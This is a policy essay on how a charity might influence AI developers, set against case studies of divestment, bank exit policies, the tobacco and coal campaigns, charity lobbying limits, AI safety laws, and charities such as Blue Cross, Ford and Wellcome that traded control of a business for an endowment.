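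Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, estimated how much a boycott raises the cost of capital. Their formula is approximately:

*P* × *V* × *g* / (1 − *g*) × (1 − *r*²)

*P* is the extra return that investors expect from shares over safe investments, *V* is the boycotted companies' fraction of the stock market, and *g* is the fraction of investors' wealth that joins the boycott. The correlation *r* measures how closely the boycotted shares move with the rest of the market. If they move almost together, other investors can swap their existing shares for boycotted ones at little risk, so a tiny discount is enough to persuade them to buy.

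In their main example, Berk and van Binsbergen set *P* at 6%, *V* at 27%, *g* at 2% and *r* at 0.93. The cost of capital then rises by about 0.0045 percentage points. Suppose a developer wants to build a $10 billion data centre and its investors expect 10% a year. The data centre has to earn $1 billion a year without the boycott and about $450,000 more with it, which is too small a difference for any company to cancel the project.

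If a third of all investors joined the boycott, the cost of capital would rise by about 11 basis points, or $11 million a year for the same data centre. Berk and van Binsbergen think socially responsible investors would need to hold over 80% of the market to make a significant difference. The OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion is about a third of 1% of a $50 trillion stock market, roughly the size of the American market in 2021. With the other inputs unchanged, a boycott by a charity of that size would raise the cost of capital by 0.07 basis points.

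These estimates assume that every other investor is ready to buy what the boycotters sell, but many are index funds, which hold the whole market in proportion. Cheng, Jondeau and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Green Investors on Stock Prices*, included such funds in their model and found increases of as much as 18 to 24 basis points for the most polluting companies, about forty to fifty times the earlier estimate. Even then, the data centre would have to earn only about 2% more. That might stop a project that was barely worthwhile, but is unlikely to stop one that a developer considered essential to keeping up with its rivals.

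The evidence on whether boycotts affect share prices is mixed. Berk and van Binsbergen found that share prices rose by about 0.24% when companies joined an index of socially responsible firms, a rise too small to distinguish from chance. Cheng and colleagues cite research by Teoh, Welch and Wazzan, who found that the boycott of companies doing business in apartheid South Africa had weak effects on share prices. They also cite Hong and Kacperczyk, who found that alcohol, tobacco and gambling shares returned about 2.5 percentage points a year more than expected. That would be a very large effect if boycotts caused all of it, but investors in tobacco companies also want higher returns to compensate for the risk of lawsuits and new taxes, which they face with or without a boycott.

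Selling also usually passes the shares and their votes to someone who cares less about the problem. Berk and van Binsbergen advise concerned investors to buy shares and use their control rights instead, which agrees with *Exit versus Voice*.

### When lenders refuse

Withholding loans can do more than selling shares, because a company may have only a few banks that know it well enough to lend to it. *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* (Green and Vallee, 2024) studied banks that had provided about 60% of the coal industry's debt financing and had promised to limit or stop lending to it. Coal companies that had relied on the strictest banks borrowed less and mostly failed to find the money elsewhere. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to the policies cut a company's annual borrowing by 20%. More exposed companies were also more likely to close power plants.

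Green and Vallee first estimated that the policies had prevented a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions between 2015 and 2021, but lowered this to 0.62 billion in the published version. That is still a large effect, but it took six years and many of the world's biggest banks. Some banks made a narrower promise to stop financing coal mining that removes mountaintops, but Haushalter, Henry and Iliev (2023) found no meaningful change in average lending or in mining. The researchers concluded that the banks had announced these policies under pressure and to look greener.

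Like coal companies, AI developers need enormous amounts of outside money, and some of it comes from a few very large investors. SoftBank, for example, made part of its investment in OpenAI conditional on the company's restructuring. A charity with $100 billion in cash might ask for safety commitments in return for new money, which would be much more effective than selling shares it already held. But this would work only if the developer had few other offers. When Anthropic went public, one charity's refusal to buy shares would have made no noticeable difference.

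### Divestment as a public accusation

Many campaigners accept that selling shares does little financial damage. They hope that when universities and churches sell, the public will see the company as disreputable, making it easier for politicians to regulate the company. Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury (2013) make the best-known case for this view in *Stranded assets and the fossil fuel divestment campaign*. They expected the campaign against fossil fuels to have a small direct effect on oil companies and thought stigma was a far greater threat to the companies.

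A review of divestment campaigns found that restrictive laws had followed almost all of them. In the South African campaign, for example, churches began withdrawing money in 1980, and Congress passed the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act in 1986. The amount of money withdrawn does not seem to have mattered much. Over three decades, only about 80 of more than 1,000 likely institutions had substantially sold their tobacco shares.

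It is hard to tell whether divestment helped cause these laws. Public anger about apartheid could have produced both the share sales and the legislation, and failed campaigns are less likely to appear in a review. Some evidence suggests that divestment affects public debate. Researchers writing in The Conversation analysed 42,000 news articles on climate change from 2011 to 2015 and concluded that the fossil fuel divestment campaign had helped ideas such as a carbon tax gain attention. But attention may not change opinions. In survey experiments in the United States, India and South Africa, telling people about fossil fuel divestment barely increased their support for climate policies.

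Stigma might work better against an AI developer than against a fossil fuel company, because people have had less time to form fixed views about AI companies than about climate change. Developers also compete for a small number of researchers, some of whom care about their employer's reputation. A charity that had once controlled the developer would attract more attention by selling than an ordinary investor would. It could sell in protest only once, though, and would then have no votes left.

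### The Rockefellers and ExxonMobil

The heirs of John D. Rockefeller tried shareholder pressure, divestment and outside campaigning against ExxonMobil, the largest descendant of Standard Oil, which Rockefeller founded in 1870. After years of private talks about climate change, members of the family sponsored four shareholder proposals in 2008. According to 6abc's *Rockefeller kin take Exxon Mobil fight public*, the family members who had filed proposals owned about 332,000 of the company's 5.4 billion shares, or 0.006%.

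The Rockefellers' famous name helped them win far more votes than their own shares carried, but too few to pass their proposals. A proposal for an independent chairman got 39.5%, one to limit greenhouse gas emissions got 30.9%, and one on renewable energy got 27.4%, according to preliminary figures in The Guardian (2008). Neva Rockefeller Goodwin, a great-granddaughter of the founder, later said the private talks had achieved one thing, which was that Exxon stopped its newspaper advertisements about climate change after she told the company they made it look silly.

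The family's charities then turned to selling their shares. In 2014 the Rockefeller Brothers Fund promised to sell its fossil fuel investments in two steps, starting with coal and tar sands, as it explains in *Fossil Fuel Divestment*. The smaller Rockefeller Family Fund, which had $130 million, announced in March 2016 that it had sold its Exxon shares, according to Common Dreams' *Rockefellers Divest from Fossil Fuels* (2016). Neither sale could have made much difference to a company of Exxon's size.

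Two small grants had much more effect. Joselow (2021) reports in *Why Exxon hates the Rockefellers, its founding family* that in 2015 the Brothers Fund gave $200,000 to the news organisation InsideClimate News, and the Family Fund gave the same amount to Columbia University's journalism school. Reporters supported by these grants found that Exxon had privately understood climate change in the 1970s but publicly disputed the science for decades. New York's attorney general opened an investigation after the stories appeared. From 2015 to 2019 the family's charities also gave more than $3 million to groups that supported lawsuits against oil companies.

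Exxon accused the Family Fund of "funding a conspiracy against us". The fund's director, Lee Wasserman, replied in Fortune (2016) that it had supported journalism about the whole industry without singling out any company. Exxon's lawyers later cited the grants in court to argue that the attorneys general were pursuing the company for political reasons. In 2025, OpenAI's lawyers similarly subpoenaed nonprofits that had opposed its restructuring and asked whether Elon Musk was funding them. A charity that pays for a campaign is likely to have its own records drawn into the dispute.

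The lawsuits have produced less than the journalism. New York took Exxon to trial, accusing it of misleading investors, and lost in December 2019. The judge said the ruling did not absolve Exxon of responsibility for climate change, because this was "a securities fraud case, not a climate change case". By 2021, five states and more than a dozen local governments had sued Exxon and other oil companies. Boulder and two other Colorado communities had brought one of these cases in 2018, with help from a group that the Family Fund supported. It reached the US Supreme Court in October 2026. Kusnetz (2026) reported in *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* that the Court's ruling could decide whether more than two dozen similar claims go ahead. The justices seemed divided, according to ABC News' *Justices divided over climate change case and liability for oil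 producers* (2026).

About $400,000 in grants helped reveal what Exxon had known and encouraged lawsuits that could become very expensive for the industry. But eleven years after the stories appeared, courts were still deciding whether the cases could proceed, and Exxon had greatly increased its oil production. A charity could also have made these grants while keeping its Exxon shares.

### The campaign against smoking

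The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, an American health charity, ran one of the largest philanthropic campaigns ever to take on an industry. It spent nearly $700 million on reducing tobacco use between 1991 and 2009, in hundreds of grants ranging from $5,000 to $99 million, according to Open Philanthropy (2013). That averages about $39 million a year. The money supported research, help for people trying to quit, and coalitions that campaigned for higher cigarette taxes and smoke-free workplaces.

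Over this period, states raised tobacco taxes and banned smoking in many public places. In 1998 the cigarette companies agreed to pay the states billions of dollars to settle lawsuits over the cost of treating sick smokers, and they raised prices to cover the payments. In *IMPACT*, a report in the foundation's own series, Chaloupka (2011) estimated that the tax and price increases and smoke-free laws since 1993 had reduced the number of smokers by 5.3 million and prevented about 60,000 deaths by 2010. Most of the benefit comes later, because smoking usually takes decades to kill. Chaloupka expected the same policies to prevent about 2.1 million deaths by 2063.

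These are estimates of what the policies achieved, and the foundation was only one of many groups behind those policies. More than 500 towns and cities had already passed rules to protect nonsmokers by 1992, according to Bridgespan. By the mid-1990s every state also had some federal money for tobacco control, as the National Academies note. *Study Shows Strong Tobacco Control Programs and Policies Can Lower Smoking Rates* acknowledges that even the main federal programme was difficult to evaluate, because the states outside it were getting help from the foundation and other sources.

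Philanthropy Roundtable, an organisation for donors, credits the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation with hastening many of the changes. But the foundation, summarising an independent assessment it had commissioned, wrote that nobody could definitively work out how much each participant had contributed (Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, 2011).

The campaign would be a success even if the foundation deserved credit for only 5% of the deaths prevented. On that assumption, it spent about $230,000 for each death prevented by 2010, but only about $6,700 for each death prevented by 2063. A charity would struggle to find many better uses for $700 million.

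The campaign had less influence over how governments spent their new money. In the settlement's first decade, states received $203.5 billion from it and from tobacco taxes but spent only $6.5 billion, about 3%, on preventing smoking and helping people quit, according to the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's *A Decade of Broken Promises* (2008).

### Closing coal plants

Michael Bloomberg's charity, Bloomberg Philanthropies, gave the environmental group Sierra Club $50 million in 2011 for its Beyond Coal campaign, and another $30 million in 2015. Much of the campaign was local legal work. In many states a public commission decides whether an electricity company may charge its customers for repairing an old power plant. The Sierra Club's lawyers and experts argued at the commissions' hearings that closing the plant would be cheaper. They also challenged permits and sued over breaches of pollution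 law.

By 2019 the owners of more than half of the country's roughly 530 coal plants had closed them or agreed to do so. Bloomberg then pledged $500 million for a broader campaign against fossil fuels.

The campaign's count includes plants that would have closed anyway. In the same years, cheap natural gas was making coal uncompetitive, electricity demand had almost stopped growing, and wind and solar power were getting cheaper. Economists generally consider gas the biggest cause of the closures. The campaign probably made the most difference where a company with a local monopoly could pass the cost of an old plant on to its customers, and so had little reason of its own to close it.

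None of the three campaigns in the table relied on divestment for its main results, although the Rockefeller charities also sold their shares.

| | Exxon | Smoking | Coal plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spending** | $400,000 on journalism, over $3 million on groups backing lawsuits | Nearly $700 million | $80 million by 2015, more later |
| **Time** | 2015 to now | 1991–2009 | 2011 to now |
| **What changed** | Public knowledge, many lawsuits | Taxes, smoke-free laws, millions fewer smokers | Over half of plants closed or due to close |
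| **The funder's part** | Clear for the journalism, uncertain for the lawsuits | Real, but impossible to separate from others' | Uncertain, because cheap gas also closed plants |

### Why these campaigns had a chance

The tobacco and coal campaigns could win one city or one plant at a time. If one city refused to ban smoking in restaurants, campaigners could try the next, and later point to the first ban that worked. Each coal plant had its own permits and hearings. Campaigners could also appeal to officials who had the power to compel a company to act, and they had measurable evidence of harm, such as deaths from lung disease or the cost of running an old plant.

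AI campaigners have fewer such openings. No American official has to approve a new model before a company releases it, so there is no hearing at which to object. The worst harms people fear have not happened, which makes them much harder to prove than lung cancer. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack is closer to the tobacco cases, because the state can point to an incident and a victim. A charity could pay for investigations and expert witnesses in such cases, but they can begin only after the damage has been done.

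For campaigners, data centres are the closest equivalent in AI to coal plants. They need land, electricity and often local permits, and a well-funded group can delay them at each step. But if delays leave a developer with less computing power, it will not necessarily test its models more carefully. It might even cut safety research to save computing power for its products.

### What a charity may spend on lobbying

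Changing the law offers more than fighting one company at a time, but American tax law limits how much charities can spend on it. The rules depend on the type of organisation:

| Type of organisation | Lobbying for or against laws | Supporting candidates |
|---|---|---|
| **Private foundation** | Effectively forbidden, with narrow exceptions | Forbidden |
| **Public charity** | Allowed if it is not a "substantial part" of its activities, or up to a fixed limit if the charity chooses one | Forbidden |
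| **Social welfare organisation** | Unlimited, if it serves the organisation's purpose | Allowed, if it is not the main activity |

The fixed limit on lobbying rises with a public charity's spending but stops at $1 million a year, which is 0.1% of spending for a charity that spends $1 billion a year. Such a charity could instead rely on the vaguer test of whether its lobbying is "substantial". In 1955 a federal appeals court held that less than 5% of one group's time and effort was not substantial, and 5% of $1 billion would be $50 million. But the tax authority has never accepted 5% as a safe limit, and a charity that guesses wrong can lose its tax exemption.

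As a public charity, the OpenAI Foundation can lobby more freely than the Gates Foundation. But it probably would not lobby for strict rules, because most of its directors also sit on the board of the company those rules would bind.

Lobbying under these rules covers attempts to influence legislation, but usually not lawsuits, evidence to regulators or balanced policy research. A charity can pay for most of what the Sierra Club's lawyers did at hearings without the spending counting towards its lobbying limit. This exemption helps less with AI as long as few regulators have power over releases.

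### Who pays for the fight over AI laws

Some of the largest sums in AI politics are industry money spent on elections, where charities cannot compete. Leading the Future, a group of political committees, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It opposes strict state rules, and its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill. Meta also created its own political committees.

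Some industry money also supports AI safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour them. Charities mostly fund research and advocacy. In October 2025 ten foundations pledged $500 million over five years to Humanity AI, but the programme's aims also include education, culture and jobs.

Campaigners have won some laws despite being outspent. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later Newsom signed a weaker bill, SB 53, which requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, which Bores had sponsored.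 The legislature's version would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law.

California's second attempt, SB 53, took about a year, far less than the tobacco campaign. But the law does not set a standard for testing or let an official hold back a model. A developer that follows a weak framework can comply with it.

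### A rule for every developer

Unlike control of one developer, a law can bind companies that the charity has no stake in. In the earlier example of five equally risky developers, stopping one lowered the chance of a catastrophe this year from 9.6% to 7.8%. A testing law that halved the danger from each developer would lower the chance to about 4.9% without stopping any of them.

On those numbers, a charity choosing between certain control of one developer and a campaign for the law should choose the campaign if its chance of success is above about 40%. That assumes the law takes effect immediately and works as intended. If the campaign takes five years, the full risk remains until then, and a charity that expects the most dangerous models within two years would do better to keep control.

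The European Union has shown that one law can require many companies to test their models. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, wherever the companies are based. American states can also regulate developers that are based elsewhere but do business in the state, but state laws are less secure. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress could override them.

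A testing law also depends on people who can judge whether a test was good. Most governments have few such experts and cannot match developers' salaries. A charity could train and pay independent testers, and campaign for a law that gives them access to unreleased models. METR and Apollo Research could then examine a model under that law, and the developer could no longer limit their testing to ten days or edit what they published. The charity could not decide what happened after a bad result, so the law would have to give a regulator or a court the power to stop the release.

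## Charities that gave up a business for an endowment

A few charities owned a business, or rights in one, and later exchanged what they owned for money. They began as insiders, unlike the foundations that fought tobacco and coal, which were always outsiders.

| Charity | What it could decide before | What it received | What it could influence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Blue Cross of California** | Nearly everything, because it ran the insurer | More than $3.2 billion, for two new foundations | Health care in the state, but hardly the insurer |
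| **Ford Foundation** | Nothing at Ford, because its shares had no votes | Roughly $650 million from the 1956 sale | The causes it funded |
| **Wellcome Trust** | Who ran a drug company, and whether to sell it | About £3.5 billion expected from the 1995 sale alone | Medical research, including the release of genome data |
| **Cystic Fibrosis Foundation** | Which research to fund, but not the price of the drugs | $3.3 billion in 2014 and $575 million in 2020 | Research on new treatments |

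None of these charities had to judge whether a product was too dangerous to release. But the missions of Blue Cross and the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation depended partly on whom a company served and what it charged, so they are the closest of the four to a charity that cares how an AI developer behaves.

### Blue Cross of California

According to Lieber's *Does Health Insurance Coverage Fall when Nonprofit Insurers Become For-Profits?* (2017), states let America's Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers operate as nonprofits from the 1930s, with tax breaks and lighter regulation. In return, they were supposed to cover people whom other insurers refused or would charge too much.

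In 1993 Blue Cross of California moved most of its assets into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, and sold some of the subsidiary's shares to the public. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that Blue Cross planned to sell up to 17.25 million shares and keep 80 million that carried ten votes each. That would have left Blue Cross with about 82% of the shares and 98% of the votes.

The state regulator approved Blue Cross's deal without requiring any payment to charity, but later decided that the deal had failed to protect the nonprofit's charitable assets. Blue Cross offered to put $100 million into a foundation, and the regulator refused. After more negotiation, the insurer agreed to give up all its assets, worth more than $3.2 billion, according to Community Catalyst's *Conversion and Preservation of Charitable Assets* (2004). The regulator had hired its own consultants to value the company,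 as Delaware later did for OpenAI.

Other states did worse. Governing reported that Nevada's regulators failed to value the state's Blue Cross plan before its assets moved to Colorado, and that Nevada received only $1.5 million for a children's health foundation.

### Limits on the foundation's votes

California's regulators got a very good price. In 1996 the California HealthCare Foundation, one of the two new charities, received 80% of the shares in WellPoint, the insurer. An ordinary owner with that stake could have replaced the whole board, but the foundation had little say over the company.

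The Blue Cross and Blue Shield Association, which licenses the Blue Cross name, did not want any single interest to control an insurer that used it. Its *California Blue Cross License Addendum* (1997) refers to measures to "protect WellPoint from being controlled by the Foundation". If anyone broke the terms, WellPoint would automatically lose the right to use the name unless the association granted a waiver.

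The main measure was a voting trust, in which a shareholder hands its votes to a trustee but keeps the dividends and the right to sell. The foundation had to put enough shares into the trust to keep its remaining votes below 50% of the total. The limit fell to 20% in May 1999 and 5% in May 2001. In June 1996 the trustee held the votes for 30.4% of WellPoint's shares, according to Wilmington Trust's *Schedule 13G* (1996).

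California HealthCare Foundation's *Amended and Restated Voting Trust Agreement* (1997) gave the trustee almost no discretion. The trustee had to support the director candidates chosen through WellPoint's own nominating process, could not propose candidates, and in most cases had to oppose removing a director. On most other questions, it voted in the same proportions as the other shareholders, so if they split 60–40 against a proposal, the trustee's votes did too.

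The association also required former directors of Blue Cross of California to make up a majority of the foundation's board until 2001. It later relaxed this rule, on conditions set out in California HealthCare Foundation's *Amendment No. 1 to the Amended and Restated Voting Trust Agreement*. If the board became evenly split between former insurance directors and others, the 20% limit would apply immediately. If the others came to outnumber the former insurance directors, the 5% limit would also apply immediately. The association evidently trusted the foundation with votes only while the insurer's former directors held a majority on its board.

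Public Citizen's *OpenAI's For-Profit Transformation Payments Must Go to New, Independent Charitable Enterprise* predicted that any shares OpenAI gave its nonprofit would probably come with restrictions, perhaps including limits on voting. The OpenAI Foundation got better terms, since its special shares let it appoint the company's directors. But company insiders also hold a majority on the Foundation's board.

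### What the new foundations achieved

The California HealthCare Foundation sold its WellPoint shares over about five years and passed a net $2.5 billion to its larger sister, The California Endowment. The foundation used part of what it kept to inform patients. Its *Health Care in California* describes a guide to 113 hospitals based on a survey of 21,000 patients, a $2.4 million assessment of nursing homes, and a comparison of private health plans for older people. Guides like these can put some pressure on insurers and hospitals, because customers can compare their options and leave.

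Since 1996, the California Endowment has made more than 22,000 grants worth over $2.9 billion, which is more than it received from the share sales, and it still has more than $3 billion. That is an excellent result for a charity that wants to improve Californians' health in general.

But California's insurance commissioner, who had no endowment, had more leverage over the insurer. In 2004 WellPoint needed the commissioner's approval for its $16.4 billion merger with Anthem. To get it, the companies promised to spend $265 million on improving health services in the state, according to The New York Times' *California Backs Merger of 2 Giant Blue Cross Plans*. That is nearly three years of grants from the California Endowment, which has given away an average of about $97 million a year.

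### What policyholders lost

*Does It Matter if Your Health Insurer Is For Profit?* (Dafny 2019) studied Blue Cross and Blue Shield plans that converted to for-profit status in 11 states, covering 28 local markets. It used data on employers' health plans from 1997 to 2009 to compare premiums before and after the conversions. It separated markets where the converting insurer was large from those where it was small, because a small insurer that raises its prices will just lose customers.

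Insurers may have converted where premiums were about to rise anyway. An earlier version of the study, by Dafny and Subramaniam Ramanarayanan, tested this by comparing those markets with ones where insurers had tried to convert and failed. Premiums had followed similar trends in both groups before the conversions, according to a passage quoted in The Incidental Economist's *For vs not for profit insurers*.

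Conversion had no significant effect on premiums when averaged over all markets. But where the converting insurer had more than about 20% of the market, premiums rose by roughly 13% in the earlier version. In a wider sample of 47 states, in Dafny's online appendix, they rose by about 10% over several years. Premiums did not clearly change where the insurer's market share was smaller.

In the wider sample, the converted insurers' premiums rose by about 15% in the markets where they were large, and their rivals took advantage by raising theirs by about 10%. Dafny found no sign that customers got better insurance for the extra money. The effect on prices was much weaker for plans in which the employer paid the medical bills itself and hired an insurer only to run the plan.

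This is good evidence that for-profit insurers are more willing to use their market power, but it is less clear that premiums rose because charities gave up the business. Dafny's appendix separates the conversions by type. Premiums rose when mutual insurers, which belong to their policyholders, became for-profit companies. When nonprofits converted directly, premiums fell, but that estimate is very uncertain. The study also leaves out California, so it cannot show what happened to WellPoint's customers there.

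The researchers Hall and Conover studied conversions in California and three other states and found no major harm. They warned that this did not mean the conversions were harmless or beneficial, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Blue Cross reorganizations in N.C., N.J. prompt fears on premiums, service*.

Lieber's study does include California, along with 15 other states. It found that five years after a conversion, the share of people with health insurance was 1.4 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been, or about a million more people across the 16 states. Coverage did not rise similarly in states where insurers had failed to convert, which makes it less likely that insurers had simply picked states where coverage was about to grow.

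However, the gains went only to healthy people without disabilities. Lieber thinks the insurers may have become more selective about their customers, leaving sick people worse off. Nonprofit Blue Cross plans were supposed to serve sick people.

### Comparing the grants with the losses

A $3.2 billion endowment that pays out 5% a year provides $160 million in annual grants. If customers were paying a total of $1.6 billion a year in premiums, a 10% increase would cost them the same amount. If they were paying more than that, a 10% increase would cost them more than the foundations could give away.

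That calculation is too simple, though, because a dollar does more good for some people than for others. A $1 million grant to a clinic for uninsured families could easily do more good than saving 10,000 employees $100 each. Some of the extra premiums also go to shareholders, which included the foundations until they sold their shares. So the foundations' grants may well have done more good than the higher premiums did harm, even if the grants added up to less than policyholders lost.

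The foundations have a harder time making up for an insurer that avoids sick customers. They can pay for a patient's treatment, but they can't order an insurer to accept that patient, and few would want to spend their whole endowment on one company's rejected applicants. Foundations created by such conversions support a much wider range of work, together giving away about $450 million a year under "a broad interpretation of the word 'health'", according to Managed Care's *Health Plan Foundations*.

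A law could do more than grants here. Lieber found that all the gains in coverage came from markets without community rating rules, which stop insurers from charging sick people much more than healthy ones. Where these rules existed, insurers found it harder to select healthy customers, whether or not a charity controlled the insurer. The Affordable Care Act later applied similar rules nationwide.

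### The Ford Foundation's shares without votes

The Ford Foundation had no control of Ford Motor Company to give up. Henry Ford and his son Edsel created the foundation in 1936, when the top rate of American estate tax was 70%. They endowed it with 3,089,908 nonvoting shares, almost 90% of the company. The family kept all 172,645 voting shares, according to Financial History (2017). Those shares made up about 5% of the company and let the family stay in charge without paying tax on the rest.

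Time's *Ford Stock for Sale* said the Ford Foundation's shares had "no voice in management". If the foundation's mission had been to make cars safer, it could not have ordered Ford to install seat belts.

The lack of votes also became a financial problem when the foundation decided to sell some of its shares. The New York Stock Exchange did not list non-voting shares, and the trustees thought votes would make the shares much easier to sell. Time's *The Ford Family Sells* reported in 1955 that the trustees and the family had agreed to give new investors 60% of the votes and leave the family with 40%, enough for working control.

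In return, the family received additional shares equal to 1.74% of the company, a paper gain of nearly $60 million. The foundation owned nearly all the other shares, so it bore most of the cost, in effect paying for votes so that it could sell them to somebody else.

None of this seems to have been a failure for the Ford Foundation, because it existed to promote human welfare in general and owned a carmaker only to pay for that. It later grew to $13.7 billion and was one of the two largest foundations in Managed Care's comparison. The foundation is a poor model for a charity that wants to influence the company it owns, since even 88% of the shares did not give it a say.

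### The Wellcome Trust's sale of a drug company

Henry Wellcome left his drug company to a charitable trust when he died in 1936. The trust was to support research that might improve "the physical conditions of mankind". It owned the whole company until 1986, when it began selling shares. In 1992 it still held 73.6%, and the High Court in London allowed it to reduce its stake to 25%, according to The Pharma Letter's *Wellcome Sell-Off Sanctioned* (1992).

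The company's shares reached £11.58 in February 1992 but had fallen to £6.88 by January 1995, a drop of about 40%. A charity with all its wealth in one drug company can lose a large part of its research budget in such a fall, whatever it thinks of the company's conduct.

Glaxo, a larger British drug company, then offered about 49% more than the market price. The trust still held 39.5% of the shares and agreed to sell them, although the company's board opposed the bid (Bagley and Khanna, 1995, *The Sale of Wellcome plc (B)*). The Independent reported that the company's managers were angry that the trust had in effect "held a gun to its head". The trust could therefore still decide the company's future with well under half of the shares.

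After the sale, the Wellcome Trust owned 4.7% of the merged company, too little to direct it. Some of the company's scientists faced layoffs, but the sale was very good for scientists elsewhere. The trust had expected to spend £156 million on medical research in 1995, according to Times Higher Education's *Wellcome's sale boosts balances* (1995). By 1999 it had assets of £12 billion and was spending £400 million a year, according to Guinness World Records' *Largest medical charity*.

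### How Wellcome's money affected the release of genome data

The trust also used its money to influence when scientists released the sequence of the human genome. It paid for the Sanger Centre near Cambridge, one of the main laboratories sequencing the genome. In February 1996 it sponsored a meeting in Bermuda, where leaders of the international project agreed that laboratories should put new stretches of sequence online, free for anyone to use, preferably within a day.

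In May 1998 the American scientist Craig Venter announced a company, later called Celera, that planned to sequence the human genome faster than the public project. It intended to earn money from its data and to patent some genes. Within days, the Wellcome Trust roughly doubled its funding for the Sanger Centre, to a total of about £200 million, so that the centre could sequence a third of the genome. The public project sped up, and both groups announced drafts in June 2000.

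The American government also paid for a large part of the project, and many of the scientists wanted open release anyway. But the trust's money clearly helped to make the data public sooner, and this cost the trust less than 2% of its 1999 assets. This is a counterexample to the claim that a charity can't use money to influence the timing of a release.

The same method would be harder to use to delay a release. Once the Sanger Centre had published a stretch of sequence, Celera could not make it secret again, so the trust could succeed without Celera's cooperation. But to keep a dangerous AI model out of use, a charity needs the cooperation of every developer that can build one. If it pays a careful laboratory to build a safer model, the dangerous one remains available, although customers might prefer the safer one.

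The trust was also paying for the laboratory whose data it wanted to release, so it did not have to persuade a profitable company to give up revenue. The closest equivalent in AI would be a charity that paid for safety tests or methods for securing software and required the researchers to publish them quickly. That could be very useful, but it would not give the charity a say over a developer's next model.

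### The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation and the price of a drug

Cystic fibrosis is an inherited disease that damages the lungs and digestive system. From 2000 onwards, the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation committed $150 million to research on it at the drug company Vertex, according to BioCentury's *CF Foundation sells royalty rights for $3.3B* (2014). In return, the foundation received royalties, a percentage of the sales of any resulting drugs.

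The research succeeded. In November 2014 the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation's affiliate sold the royalties for $3.3 billion, 22 times what the foundation had committed. The foundation said it would use the money to expand research, care and programmes for patients (Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, 2014). Its mission is far narrower than the Ford Foundation's, but money serves much of it well, because many laboratories can look for treatments and will do so if paid.

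Kalydeco, the first of the drugs, could cost more than $300,000 a year, according to Common Dreams' *As Health Nonprofit Cashes In, Cystic Fibrosis Drug Remains Unaffordable for Most* (2014). WHYY's *With big money comes big questions for Cystic Fibrosis Foundation* reported that Vertex gave it free to uninsured people who earned less than $150,000, so private and public insurers paid most of the cost.

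A royalty is a right to a share of sales and carries no power to set prices. It also gave the foundation a reason not to complain about high prices. The royalties ranged from under 10% of sales to slightly above 10%, according to BioCentury's *Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, Royalty Pharma deal* (2014). At 10%, a year of treatment costing $300,000 would earn the royalty holder $30,000, and halving the price would halve that. The buyer paid $3.3 billion partly because it expected Vertex to keep prices high.

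The sale reduced this conflict of interest, because the foundation would now lose less if Vertex cut its prices. But the foundation still held a smaller royalty interest until Royalty Pharma agreed to buy it for $575 million and possibly $75 million more (Royalty Pharma 2020). By then the foundation had billions of dollars and less reason to stay quiet about the price. It could criticise the price and help patients pay, but neither would force Vertex to charge less.

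The foundation probably had its best chance to influence the price in 2000, before the drugs existed and while the company still needed money for research. But demanding a lower price at that point might have made the project less attractive to Vertex, and patients would have been worse off with no drug than with an expensive one.

### When the mission depends on the company

In all four cases, money worked well for things that many people could do, which includes most of what a charity needs in order to fund medical research. Researchers at hundreds of universities can use a Wellcome grant, and if one laboratory refuses the conditions, another will accept them. Money worked less well when the charity needed one particular company to act against its own financial interest, as it would if its mission were to make one AI developer delay a model.

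The breadth of a charity's mission matters less than whether the mission depends on one company's decisions. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation deals with a single disease, yet money helped it a great deal with research and very little with drug prices. The OpenAI Foundation's mission covers all of humanity, but part of it depends on what OpenAI does.

These four cases are a small sample and not a random one, since they are well known largely because the charities received so much money. A study of ordinary conversions would include more places like Nevada, where the public got almost nothing. Only Blue Cross and Wellcome gave up real control of a company, so the other two cases show the limits of owning shares or royalties rather than the effects of losing control.

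It is also unclear what the charities would have done if they had kept their businesses. Blue Shield of California, a different insurer from Blue Cross, stayed nonprofit, but Lieber notes that the state took away its tax exemption in 2014 for failing to offer affordable coverage or other public benefits. A nonprofit Blue Cross might have disappointed its sickest customers too.

The harms these companies cause may also be easier to correct than those of a dangerous AI model. If an insurer charges too much, a regulator can limit next year's premiums, and a government can negotiate a lower price for a drug already on sale. Charities that gave up control of such companies could therefore hope that someone else would fix the problem later, but a charity that gives up its say over an AI release may not be able to rely on that.

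## Contracts and share classes that keep particular decisions

A charity that sells an AI developer could keep control of some decisions, for example through a veto over releases. A charity that never owned a developer could offer one money in return for the same veto or a seat on the board. Charities, founders and investors have tried several such arrangements, mostly outside AI, and some worked much better than others once they became expensive for the company.

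### What a contract leaves out

The economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore explained in papers from 1986 and 1990 why ownership matters even between parties who have a contract. No contract can cover every situation, and whoever owns the asset decides in the situations it doesn't cover. Economists call this power the residual rights of control.

Suppose a developer promises a charity two weeks to test every new chatbot before release. Two years later, the developer builds an agent to do research inside the company. The charity thinks the promise should apply, but the agent is not a chatbot and won't be released. Because the developer owns the model, it can use the agent without letting the charity test it.

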